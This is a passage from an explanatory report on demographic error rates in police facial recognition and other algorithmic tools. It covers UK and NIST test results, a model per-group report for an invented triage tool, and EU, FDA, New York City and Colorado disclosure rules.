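The new mix reverses the order of the two worst-served groups. In the test, Black people had the highest rate, but with the arrest mix Asian people have a rate more than three times as high as Black people. (The higher rate for Asian men than for Asian women could be chance, so the 5.1% is uncertain.)

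Correcting the mix without separating women from men would give a tolerable-sounding rate of 1.4% for Black people, even though the software returns a wrong candidate in one of every ten searches for a Black woman who isn't in the database. Results by gender alone are also misleading. At 0.80, the rates were 3.8% for women and 1.5% for men, but without the Black women, the women's rate would be about 1.2%, lower than the men's. At 0.75 and 0.70, women had higher rates than men in all three ethnic groups.

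### Who ends up on the candidate list

These rates are grouped by the person in the probe image, but a false match harms the person whose custody photograph the software returns, who may become a suspect. Most, but not all, false candidates belong to the same group as the person in the probe image, so the National Physical Laboratory also counted who came first on the candidate lists. The table uses its results at a threshold of 0.70, with the probe images weighted to match arrests.

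| Group | Share of arrests | Share of false top candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Asian women | 1% | 4% |
| Asian men | 7% | 27% |
| Black women | 1% | 9% |
| Black men | 9% | 16% |
| White women | 13% | 14% |
| White men | 69% | 29% |

With equal numbers of probe images from each group, Black women would make up 37% of false top candidates instead of 9%. The laboratory reasonably concludes that the mix of probe images can matter more than bias in the software, but police partly determine that mix. In 2025, ethnic minorities made up 24% of the people South Wales officers chose to check with a face scan, compared with about 7% of the population, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026).

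The test database was also balanced, with about 30,000 photographs from each of the six groups, and the real one almost certainly isn't. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) gives the rule that a low false positive rate grows in proportion to the number of photographs in the database. If the real database's 19 million photographs had the same mix as arrests, about 190,000 would show Black women, six times as many as in the test, and about 1.6 million would show Black men, 54 times as many.

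At a threshold of 0.80, police could then expect roughly 0.6 wrong candidates per search for a Black woman and 0.2 for a Black man. The gap would be threefold instead of 25-fold, but both groups would have far more false matches than in the test. This calculation is rough because it assumes that false matches stay within a group, and because the rate for Black men comes from about two false positives. The test's zero for white men also seems unreliable, since the real database would contain over 400 times as many photographs of them as the test did.

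### The dispute over the threshold

Wilding and Boffey reported in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, for Liberty Investigates and the Guardian, that police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024, 15 months before the public did. The National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher threshold, and according to its own documents, this significantly reduced the bias. The share of searches that returned a potential match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the council reversed the decision the following month.

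Home Office tests in 2022 had already found that a new version of the algorithm returned seven times as many correct matches as the old one but produced more false positives for women than for men. The data-protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), learned of the bias only in late November 2025. The ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) calls this disappointing, given its regular contact with the Home Office and the police.

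The forces' complaint is reasonable only if the higher threshold removed many correct matches. It would not have done so on the laboratory's pictures, where the software still found the right person in 92% of searches at a threshold of 0.90. If the software performs as well on police images and the new threshold was no higher than 0.90, at most about 15% of searches could have had a correct match to find, since only 14% returned anyone at the new threshold. At least 41 of every 56 candidate lists at the old setting would then have contained only the wrong people.

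But correct matches from blurred police stills could score much lower, in which case the forces lost real leads. The published results don't show whether this happened, because the test included no CCTV images. Running CCTV stills of people with known identities through the same software would have shown how many correct matches each threshold loses, and could have shown whether an intermediate setting would be enough. On the laboratory's pictures, moving from 0.80 to 0.85 lowers the rate for Black women from 9.9% to 1.2% and loses only 1.6 percentage points of correct matches.

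### Whether trained staff catch the errors

The Home Office and the police reply that the software makes no decisions. A trained operator and an investigating officer must both examine a potential match, and officers must find other evidence before they act. As of November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches, according to the police documents that Wilding and Boffey obtained.

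This is a serious defence, since being on a candidate list does not by itself mean being arrested, and staff can probably dismiss many false candidates quickly. But the software selects the people who look most like the suspect, so staff may struggle to tell the remaining candidates apart. The laboratory left human review out of its test, so its results can't show how many wrong candidates staff reject, or whether staff reject them equally well for every group.

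The best evidence on this is a report that the police inspectorate, HMICFRS, published in November 2026 after an inspection requested by the Home Office. Bot Mutiny, summarising the Guardian's coverage, reports that some investigators didn't know that search results were intelligence rather than evidence. Some acted on potential matches without making enough further enquiries, and in a small number of cases, relying too heavily on the results led to inappropriate action. Inspectors also found that users had uploaded images that were blurred or showed several faces.

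These findings show that the safeguard sometimes fails, but not how often. Even rare failures matter because police run so many searches. *Facial recognition technology* (2026), a blog post by CaraComp, which sells face-comparison software, reports the inspectorate's count of 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, 74% of which returned at least one possible match. Staff therefore had about 216,000 candidate lists to review. If they confirmed the wrong person in one list in 1,000, about 216 people a year would wrongly come under suspicion.

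The absence of reported wrongful arrests is weak evidence that operators don't confirm wrong matches. Forces don't always record their use of the search, so a suspect may never find out that it produced their name. A count of arrests would also miss people who were wrongly questioned but not arrested. To test this directly, evaluators could give operators candidate lists with known answers, including many without the right person, and count how often they confirm a wrong match for each group.

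### The replacement and the planned law

The Home Office has bought a new algorithm, IDEMIA's MBSS, for a national face-matching service. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the laboratory's test, it can search very accurately at settings with no significant variation between demographic groups. At a threshold of 0.85, the old software's differences in false positives weren't statistically significant either, although the rate was 1.2% for Black women and zero for white women. With only about 60 people in a group, a worrying gap can easily fail to reach significance.

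The Home Office planned to begin operational testing in early 2026. The inspectorate's November report still described the algorithm as more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities, which suggests the old software was in use for at least part of the inspection.

The inspectors also found that no comprehensive law governs the technology, though the government had promised one a week earlier. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) announces specific powers and duties for police and an independent body that can monitor compliance and enforce standards. Such a body could require police to disclose their thresholds, which outsiders need in order to tell which row of the laboratory's results applies.

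### Tests of live face recognition

Live systems compare passers-by with a watchlist and alert officers to possible matches. With these systems, a false match harms the person in front of the camera. Shaun Thompson, an anti-knife-crime activist in London, says police detained him for 30 minutes after cameras wrongly identified him.

In its Corsight test, published in March 2026, the National Physical Laboratory used video from five police deployments in London and Cardiff in the summer of 2022. The same 401 participants had walked past the cameras among a crowd of about 132,000, usually ten times each. This footage is much closer to real use than posed photographs, but it is still a somewhat easy test because every day was bright and the organisers had asked participants not to look down at their phones.

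Some forces have used a threshold of 55 on Corsight's scale, which differs from Cognitec's. At that threshold, the system recognised 89% of the participants on the watchlist as they passed. The rate varied slightly more by place and day (84% to 93%) than by ethnicity and gender (86% to 94%). More Black participants attended on the day with the best results, so part of the difference between groups comes from the conditions that day.

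The threshold also affected false alerts. The table shows the share of walks that set off a false alert when the watchlist held 180,000 photographs.

| Threshold | White people | Black men | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.30% | 3.14% | 10.24% |
| 45 | 0.12% | 1.76% | 5.02% |
| 50 | 0% | 0.59% | 2.67% |
| 55 | 0% | 0.20% | 0.83% |
| 63 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Real watchlists are smaller, so the laboratory divided these rates by 10 to estimate them for a list of 18,000. It judged the system equitable at a threshold of 55 because the differences weren't statistically significant. "Undecided" would be a more accurate verdict, because only seven false alerts occurred at that setting. They affected three people, and the published rates imply that one Black woman accounted for five of them. For Black women, the estimate with 18,000 photographs is about 1 false alert in 1,200 walks. That is within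 the limit of 1 in 1,000 suggested by police guidance, but an approximate 95% interval extends to 1 in 400.

Reports from deployments often lack a useful denominator for error rates. Police in Western Australia scanned 1,380,882 faces in a five-month trial, made 122 arrests and counted nine incorrect alerts, according to Bot Mutiny. That is about one incorrect alert per 153,000 faces, or one per 14 arrests. Neither figure shows whether some groups were more likely to set off an incorrect alert.

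The laboratory first used these participants to test NEC's NeoFace for the Metropolitan and South Wales forces, in a report published in 2023. It found no significant differences between groups at the recommended threshold, but more false alerts for Black people at lower ones. Black women also had the highest false positive rates in the Cognitec test and, at most thresholds, in the Corsight test. These results aren't independent confirmations, because the tests used the same 60 Black women and the same custody photographs.

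### NIST's larger tests

A 2019 study by NIST, the US standards institute, provides better confirmation. It used about 18 million photographs of more than 8 million people, enough to measure very low error rates in many groups. False positive rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to 100. They were generally higher for women than for men, and were high for people from West and East Africa and East Asia in most of the algorithms tested. The problem for Black women in the British tests is therefore unlikely to be peculiar to the 60 participants.

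Newer software still has such gaps. The best system of March 2025 produced 358 false positives among West African women over 65 for every one among Eastern European men aged 35 to 50, according to research in a Federation of American Scientists article cited by CaraComp. The figure appears to come from NIST's continuing tests. It compares two extreme groups, so it exaggerates the typical gap, and the lower rate may be close to zero.

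The photographs NIST used in 2019 came from police mugshots, visa and other immigration applications, and border crossings. Nearly everyone in them faced the camera at close range, and most stood still for it. A street camera often captures a small face from above, in motion or half in shadow. NIST also grouped many people by country of birth, while British police use self-defined ethnicity. NIST's results are good evidence of which groups are most exposed to false matches, but they can't establish the error rate of a search that starts from a British CCTV still.

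## What a per-group report contains and what the rules require

The 5.5% false positive rate for Black people in the British face-search test is hard to interpret without the threshold, the share of women among those tested and the number of photographs in the database. A useful report includes these facts with each result.

### A model report for a triage tool

Take an invented tool for emergency departments. It reads a patient's vital signs and the triage nurse's note, and flags patients who may need intensive care within 24 hours. The text of its report could be as short as this:

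> The tool helps triage nurses decide which patients a doctor should see first. It is not for patients under 18 or women in labour. The target population is all adults who arrive at the emergency departments of the region's 30 hospitals in 2027. The provider tested the tool on a random sample of 40,000 adults who came in 2025, with one visit each. None of them were in the training data. An event is admission to intensive care or death within 24 hours. At the threshold of 0.10, the tool missed 15% of events and wrongly flagged 12% of other patients. The sample leaves out two hospitals with separate records, and patients who left before a nurse saw them. Ethnicity comes from hospital records, which had it wrong for 6% of the 400 patients the provider asked. In March 2026, before running the test, the provider chose the groups and set the largest acceptable gap at 5 percentage points.

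The table gives the share of events missed. Each gap is the difference in percentage points between the group and all other patients, and the brackets contain 95% intervals. The adjusted gap controls for the patient's main complaint and the length of the nurse's note.

| Group and reason | Patients | Events | Missed | Raw gap | Adjusted gap | What the hospital should do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
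| All patients | 40,000 | 2,000 | 15.0% (13.5 to 16.6) | | | Triage unflagged patients as before |
| 80 and over: serious illness may cause no fever | 5,000 | 500 | 22.0% (18.6 to 25.8) | 9.3 (5.3 to 13.3) | 8.1 (4.0 to 12.2) | Recheck unflagged patients every hour |
| Interpreter needed: nurses write shorter notes | 2,400 | 120 | 25.0% (18.1 to 33.4) | 10.6 (2.7 to 18.5) | 2.0 (−5.5 to 9.5) | Call the interpreter before triage |
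| Black patients: oxygen sensors can read too high on dark skin | 3,200 | 160 | 20.0% (14.5 to 26.9) | 5.4 (−1.0 to 11.8) | 5.0 (−1.4 to 11.4) | Confirm doubtful readings with a blood test, and report misses to the provider |
| Women: heart attacks may cause less typical symptoms | 20,800 | 900 | 15.6% (13.3 to 18.1) | 1.0 (−2.1 to 4.2) | 0.7 (−2.4 to 3.8) | Nothing extra |
| Learning disability: patients may struggle to describe symptoms | 210 | Under 11 | Not published | Not published | Not published | Treat performance as unknown, and never rely on the lack of a flag |

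The interval for patients who needed an interpreter is wide because only 120 of them had an event.

For these patients, most of the gap disappears after adjustment, which suggests that short notes are the cause, though the adjusted interval is too wide to be sure. For patients over 80, adjustment changes little, so the provider probably has to improve the tool, and nurses have to compensate for the gap until then. The result for Black patients is undecided because the interval includes both zero and gaps well above the 5-point limit, so reporting it as "no significant difference" would be accurate but misleading.

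A hospital can use the table to forecast how many events the tool will miss among its own patients. If half of its seriously ill patients are over 80, it should expect the tool to miss about 17% of all events rather than 15%. The hospital also needs the same kind of table for false alarms, to work out how many extra patients doctors will have to see quickly.

The form goes back to *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2019), which proposed that every released model should come with a short document covering its intended use, test data, measures and limitations, with results for single groups and for combinations of them. In its example card for a smile detector, "smiling" results were wrong more often for older men than for other groups. Many developers now publish model cards, but *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) notes that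 the cards differ in which evaluations they report. The triage report adds information that a developer of a general model often can't know, such as the target population and what staff should do about a gap.

### Results too small to publish

The last row omits a result to protect patients' privacy. Suppose only four patients with a learning disability became seriously ill and the tool missed all four. Anyone who knew that a neighbour with a learning disability had been in intensive care could learn from the report that the tool had missed him. Publishers of health statistics therefore often withhold small counts. For example, the US agency that runs Medicare prohibits publishing counts from 1 to 10, or percentages that would reveal them.

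If a table withholds one group's number of misses but gives the total and the number for every other group, a reader can find the missing count by subtraction. To prevent this, the publisher has to withhold a second number or round the total. Two reports that differ by only a few patients create the same risk.

A better remedy is to make the group larger by combining several years or hospitals. The provider can also give the exact figures to a regulator under a duty of confidentiality. Merging the group into "any disability" is less useful because most wheelchair users can describe chest pain well, so the merged rate could hide the problem that put the group on the list.

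Imprecision alone is not a reason to withhold a result. If 12 volunteers who agreed to publication each had an event and the tool missed three of the events, the report can give the miss rate as 25%, with an interval from 9% to 53%. Whether the result is published or withheld, the table should still list the group and the reason for including it, because a reader who doesn't see the row may assume there was nothing to worry about.

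A provider could also use small cells to hide bad results, for example by dividing patients over 80 by sex, ethnicity and hospital until every count is too small to publish. Reporting the broad group alongside the narrow ones prevents this.

### Article 13 and Annex IV of the AI Act

No major rule requires a report quite like this one. The rules differ in what they ask for and in who receives it.

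| Rule | Results by group | Main recipient | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 13 | Performance for specific groups, "when appropriate" | Deployer | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| AI Act, Annex IV | Accuracy for specific groups | Authorities | Same dates |
| FDA guidance on AI-enabled devices | Performance by subgroup, as a recommendation | FDA | Draft |
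| New York City, Local Law 144 | Selection or scoring rates by sex and ethnicity | Public | In force |
| Colorado, Senate Bill 26-189 | None | Deployer receives known limitations | Applies from January 2027 |

The European Commission's *Article 13* requires providers to give deployers instructions for use that include the system's expected accuracy and the measures used to test it. Under point (3)(b)(v), the instructions must also include, "when appropriate", the system's performance for the specific people or groups on whom the provider intends it to be used. The same qualifier applies to information about the test data.

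"When appropriate" makes sense for some systems. Software that balances an electricity grid is on the high-risk list but doesn't assess people, so it has no error rates to report by group. For a tool that sorts CVs or patients, it is hard to see when results by group would be inappropriate. But the article doesn't say how to decide, so a provider could argue that reporting them was inappropriate because its groups were too small or nobody had asked for the results.

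A provider that has found a serious gap seems to have less discretion. Point (iii) requires the instructions to include any known or foreseeable circumstance of use that may lead to risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, without the qualifier "when appropriate". If the triage tool misses 22% of seriously ill patients over 80, using it on them is arguably such a circumstance. The discretion in point (v) would then matter most for providers that found small gaps or never checked for gaps.

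Annex IV lists the contents of the technical documentation that a provider keeps for the authorities. They include the system's accuracy for the specific groups on whom the provider intends it to be used. They also include the measures used to assess potentially discriminatory impacts, an explanation of why the performance measures suit the system, and signed and dated test reports. Each item is required only "as applicable" to the system, but the annex doesn't repeat "when appropriate" for group accuracy.

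A provider might therefore have the per-group figures on file but leave them out of the instructions. The hospital that uses the tool has no general right to see the file, but it can make the per-group table a condition of purchase.

### The draft European standards

The Act doesn't specify which measure to use, how many cases are enough or how to express uncertainty. Harmonised standards are supposed to supply these details. Davis and Schmidt (2025), in *Standardised bias?*, explain that a provider who follows these standards can presume it complies with the Act's corresponding requirements.

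The two most relevant drafts here are prEN 18283, on bias, and prEN 18284, on dataset quality. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a project page of the German standards institute DIN, describes prEN 18283 as covering concepts, measures and requirements for assessing and treating bias, including bias in the data used to assess a system. It lists a draft dated November 2026. According to DIN's page on prEN 18284, that standard will define metrics and methods for assessing qualities such as representativeness, and will apply to test data as well as training data. The page listed no draft as of August 2026.

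Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a status list from Luxembourg, showed both drafts still under development in July, along with a draft on transparency that could affect what the instructions for use contain. A provider preparing for December 2027 can read the bias draft now but can't yet rely on it for a presumption of compliance.

The committee found it difficult to settle on measures of bias. In the June 2025 outline of the bias standard, Davenport, who convenes the working group, wrote "help welcomed" next to the section called "Measures of bias". The group also decided not to standardise the conditions for using sensitive data, because it lacked the expertise. Davenport asked how anyone could standardise a phrase like "strictly necessary".

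Davis and Schmidt doubt that technical bodies should settle what counts as unfair, because the answer depends on the setting and is politically disputed. A standard for every kind of system may be too vague to help or too rigid to fit, and the engineers who write it have no mandate to choose between people's interests. Groups with different base rates generally can't be equal on every error measure, so engineers who required equality on one measure would be deciding who bears the errors.

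A reporting standard avoids much of this problem. It could require the number of events, an interval, the threshold and a reason for each group without setting a maximum gap. Two providers' reports would then be comparable, and regulators, courts and buyers would still judge how large a gap is acceptable.

### The FDA's draft guidance

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration published draft guidance on AI-enabled medical devices in January 2025. Al-Faruque (2025) reports in *FDA issues draft guidance on developing and managing AI-enabled devices* that the guidance covers a device's whole life, from design to monitoring after sale. The guidance recommends that companies report performance for subgroups defined by characteristics such as age, sex and ethnicity, and it includes an example of a model card. The law firm Hogan Lovells says in *AI as health care* that the FDA increasingly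 expects developers to validate performance across representative populations and to address bias upfront.

The guidance is still a draft. The FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* put it on the lower-priority list of documents to finalise, and the agency did not finalise it that year. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that it is now among the agency's top priorities for the fiscal year ending in September 2027. The same plans list final guidance on pulse oximeters, the oxygen sensors in the triage example, as a second-tier priority. The accuracy of a triage tool's oxygen readings limits how reliable it can be for dark-skinned patients, so that guidance may matter to AI developers too.

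Even a final version wouldn't bind companies, because FDA guidance only makes recommendations. But the FDA can ask for more data before it clears a device, so companies have a strong reason to follow the guidance.

### New York City's impact ratios

New York City's Local Law 144 goes further than the other rules in one respect, because it makes results by group public. Since July 2023, the city has barred employers from using certain automated tools in hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has examined the tool within the past year and the employer has posted a summary of the audit online. The auditor calculates, for each sex, each ethnic category and each combination of the two:

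impact ratio = group's selection rate / selection rate of the group with the highest rate

If a tool selects 20% of men and 15% of women, the impact ratio for women is 0.75. Federal guidelines from 1978 generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool, although other discrimination laws still apply. The city's rules also don't require a confidence interval. If the tool had assessed only 20 men and 20 women, selecting one more woman would raise the ratio from 0.75 to 1.

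For tools that give a score, the auditor instead compares the share of each group that scores above the median of all applicants. This can hide a gap among the highest scorers. If 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply and 500 of each score above the median, the impact ratio is 1. But if the top 200 scores belong to 150 men and 50 women, and the employer interviews only those 200, women are a third as likely as men to get an interview.

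The ratio also measures selection rates rather than error rates. In the next example, the tool selects equal shares of men and women but misses qualified women much more often than qualified men.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Qualified applicants | 200 | 200 |
| Selected applicants | 200 | 200 |
| Qualified applicants among those selected | 160 | 100 |
| Selection rate | 20% | 20% |
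| Qualified applicants missed | 20% | 50% |

The impact ratio is again 1, so the audit would show no problem. A low ratio can also have an innocent explanation, if one group's applicants have less of the required experience. The city had a practical reason for its choice, since hiring records don't show how rejected applicants would have done the job. An employer could get some evidence by having experienced recruiters judge a random sample of CVs, including rejected ones, without seeing the tool's scores.

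Audits should use historical data, meaning records from the tool's actual use. An employer may rely on an audit of other employers' records only if it contributed its own records or has never used the tool. Test data are allowed when there aren't enough historical data for a statistically significant audit, and the summary must explain where the test data came from. Preferring real applicants fits the principle that a test should match the deployment. But most applicants in a pooled audit may come from other companies, and the combined ratio can be 0.9 even if the ratio at one company is 0.6. Historical data also leave out applicants who didn't state their sex or ethnicity, though the summary must include the number of these applicants.

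An auditor may leave a category out of the ratios if it makes up less than 2% of the data. Because the threshold is a percentage, a group of 3,000 among 200,000 applicants could be left out, even though it is large enough for a precise selection rate. The summary must still give the group's number of applicants and its rate, so readers can calculate the ratio themselves. They can't do this for older or disabled applicants, because the law doesn't cover age or disability.

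### Colorado and federal policy

Colorado's AI Act of May 2024 would have gone further by giving developers and deployers a duty of care to avoid algorithmic discrimination. The state postponed the Act's start from February to 30 June 2026 (Lowenstein Sandler, *Colorado's AI Landscape*). A lawsuit from Elon Musk and an intervention by the US Justice Department followed (LawFuel, *Colorado's AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado's AI Act*). On 27 April 2026 a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement (Scace 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*).

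Colorado's 2024 Act never took effect because Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement on 14 May. The new law removes the duty of care (Ropes & Gray, *Colorado Scales Back AI Law with Targeted Implications for Health Care*, 2026). Existing state laws against discrimination still apply to automated decisions, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026).

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) lists what developers must give deployers from 1 January 2027. The list includes the intended uses and known harmful uses, the categories of training data, known limitations and risks, and instructions for monitoring and human review. It doesn't mention test data or results by group.

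The word "known" gives developers a reason not to test. A developer that finds its tool rejects too many qualified older applicants probably has to disclose this as a known limitation, but it would have nothing to disclose if it had never measured. A duty to test, or at least to state which groups the developer has not tested, would remove this incentive.

The law focuses on the individual instead. Deployers must tell people that they use such a tool, explain an adverse decision within 30 days and, where commercially reasonable, offer a human review. CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* reports that, at the signing, state senate president James Coleman described applying for a job and hearing nothing, then getting it two weeks later as "James, not Rashad". Under the new law, a rejected applicant would learn that software had played a part. But neither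 that notice nor a review of one application would show whether the software rejects applicants named Rashad more often than those named James, because finding that out requires comparing many applications.

Crenshaw (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, noted that the draft rules of 6 October kept the January start. The attorney general promised to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adapt. The Chamber objected that this promise isn't binding and asked for at least twelve months after the final rules are published.

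US federal policy has moved away from measuring effects on groups. Under the legal doctrine of disparate impact, a practice that looks neutral can be unlawful if it harms one group disproportionately without sufficient justification. In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing such rules. In December 2025, the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its regulations on discrimination by organisations that receive federal funds. The order could not repeal the statute on employment discrimination, so workers can still sue over disparate impact, and statistics by group remain relevant evidence.

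The Trump administration has also challenged state AI laws. Sequeira (2026) reports in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* that a federal proposal of July 2026 singled out Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination, which the state had already repealed. American providers therefore face less federal pressure than in 2024 to measure performance gaps between groups, though those that sell high-risk systems in Europe will still have to do so.

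### What providers disclose in practice

Disclosure is limited even where rules exist. For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers for the documents that Local Law 144 requires. They found audit summaries from 18 employers and notices to applicants from 13. The other employers weren't necessarily breaking the law, because it covers only tools that replace or substantially assist human decisions, and employers judge for themselves whether theirs do. When an employer publishes nothing, an outsider can't tell whether it has no such tool or has decided not to publish.

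The New York State Comptroller reported in December 2025 that the city department in charge of enforcement had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. State auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases.

Medical devices come with more documentation, but little of it concerns demographic groups. *A scoping review of reporting gaps in FDA-approved AI medical devices* (Muralidharan, Adewale and colleagues, 2024) examined the public documents for 692 devices authorised up to 2023. Only 3.6% gave the race or ethnicity of the people in the studies, and 81.6% gave no information on age. These figures cover only who was in the data. Per-group error rates require more information, so they are probably reported even less often. The FDA may have seen results that the public summaries leave out, but a hospital choosing a device usually has only the summary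 and whatever the company agrees to send.

The evidence hadn't clearly improved by the end of 2025. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, linked only 34 of the 1,357 devices to registered prospective trials. Three devices had been evaluated on outcomes such as death or readmission. Lunde describes most studies as observational, with small, homogeneous patient groups and limited subgroup analyses.

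For general-purpose models, Reuel and colleagues reviewed 186 reports that developers published at a model's release and 248 later sources, most of them by outsiders. They scored each from 0 to 3 for its detail on each of seven subjects. A score of 0 means no evaluation, 1 means a vague mention, 2 means concrete results with little on the method, and 3 means enough detail to understand the result. Developers' reports averaged 0.77, and outside evaluations averaged 2.64.

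This comparison exaggerates the difference. The team included developers' reports whether or not they contained an evaluation, but found outside work by searching for evaluations. A paper about bias in language models will almost always score well on bias. The developers' low score is still informative, because buyers often read nothing else.

One of the seven subjects was performance disparity, meaning differences in performance between groups. The quarterly figures for the 186 release reports imply an average score of about 0.7, which is below the score for a vague mention. The average was about 0.6 for models released in 2023 and 0.7 in both 2024 and the first nine months of 2025. Reporting on bias and environmental costs declined over time, but reporting on performance disparity was low throughout.

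| Developer | Average detail on performance disparity (0 to 3) |
|---|---|
| BigScience | 2.33 |
| Cohere | 2.0 |
| Google | 1.33 |
| OpenAI | 1.18 |
| Meta | 0.75 |
| Anthropic | 0.67 |
| DeepSeek | 0.6 |
| Ai2, AI21 Labs, Hugging Face, Z.ai | 0 |

BigScience and Cohere are known for multilingual models, so results by language may account for their high scores. The scores measure how much a developer wrote rather than whether the tests were sound. They also concern models before anyone adapts them to a use, so they provide little information about hiring or medical products built on those models. A provider of such a product can learn from the scores that the model's developer has probably not done the product's per-group testing.

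### Objections to publishing results by group

Reuel and colleagues interviewed ten people who work for model developers, and some said companies worry that a published performance gap between groups will end up in a lawsuit or a headline. One called bias "something we downplay" in the current political climate. Another said evaluations often run only if they help adoption, affect business figures "or if regulation forces us". Ten interviews can't show how common these attitudes are, but the low disclosure figures are consistent with them.

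The fear is reasonable, but it is a poor reason not to measure. A tool that misses serious illness more often in patients over 80 harms those patients whether or not anyone has calculated the rate, and a court may order the calculation later. A voluntary system does penalise honesty, because a provider that publishes a 9-point gap looks worse than a competitor that publishes nothing. A duty on every provider removes this penalty. Reuel and colleagues also propose safe harbours to protect companies that report in good faith. This protection should cover reporting but not the decision to continue with a harmful tool, or a company could gain immunity for that decision just by publishing its results.

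A second objection is that providers can choose which results to publish. A provider that tests 20 groups and publishes the ten best results can truthfully report only small gaps. It can also report results only at thresholds where the gaps are small. In the laboratory test of the British face search, the false positive rate for Black women was 9.9% at one setting and 1.2% at the next.

Fixed categories, as in Local Law 144, prevent this kind of selection, but they also miss any group the legislators left out. A minimum list set by the regulator or the buyer, with additions from the provider's own risk analysis, deals with both problems. The report should name any group the provider considered and dropped, and give results at the threshold the deployer will use. A provider could still lie, so an authority or an outside evaluator needs access to the underlying results.

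The hardest objection to answer is that reports reassure people without changing anything. Reuel and colleagues warn that publicising gaps could encourage superficial compliance, and that reporting duties burden small developers most. British police chiefs knew that their face search was biased, but still returned to the lower threshold when forces complained about losing leads.

Other cases went better. After *Gender Shades* named the companies it studied, they acted on the disparities. The maker of the health-cost score worked with the researchers on a version that reduced the measured bias by 84%. In both cases outsiders had produced the results, and each company had a specific fault to fix. These well-known successes may not be typical, but they suggest that a report is more likely to lead to changes if someone other than the provider reads it and can object.

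The last column of the triage table is meant to help with this. An inspector can use the hospital's records to check whether staff followed an instruction like "Recheck unflagged patients every hour", which isn't possible with a general commitment to fairness. A provider can also set a limit in advance, such as withdrawing the tool for patients over 80 if it still misses more than 20% of their events after the next update. The hospital can then check the next report against that limit. If a provider refuses to set any such limit, that is useful for the buyer to know before signing the contract.
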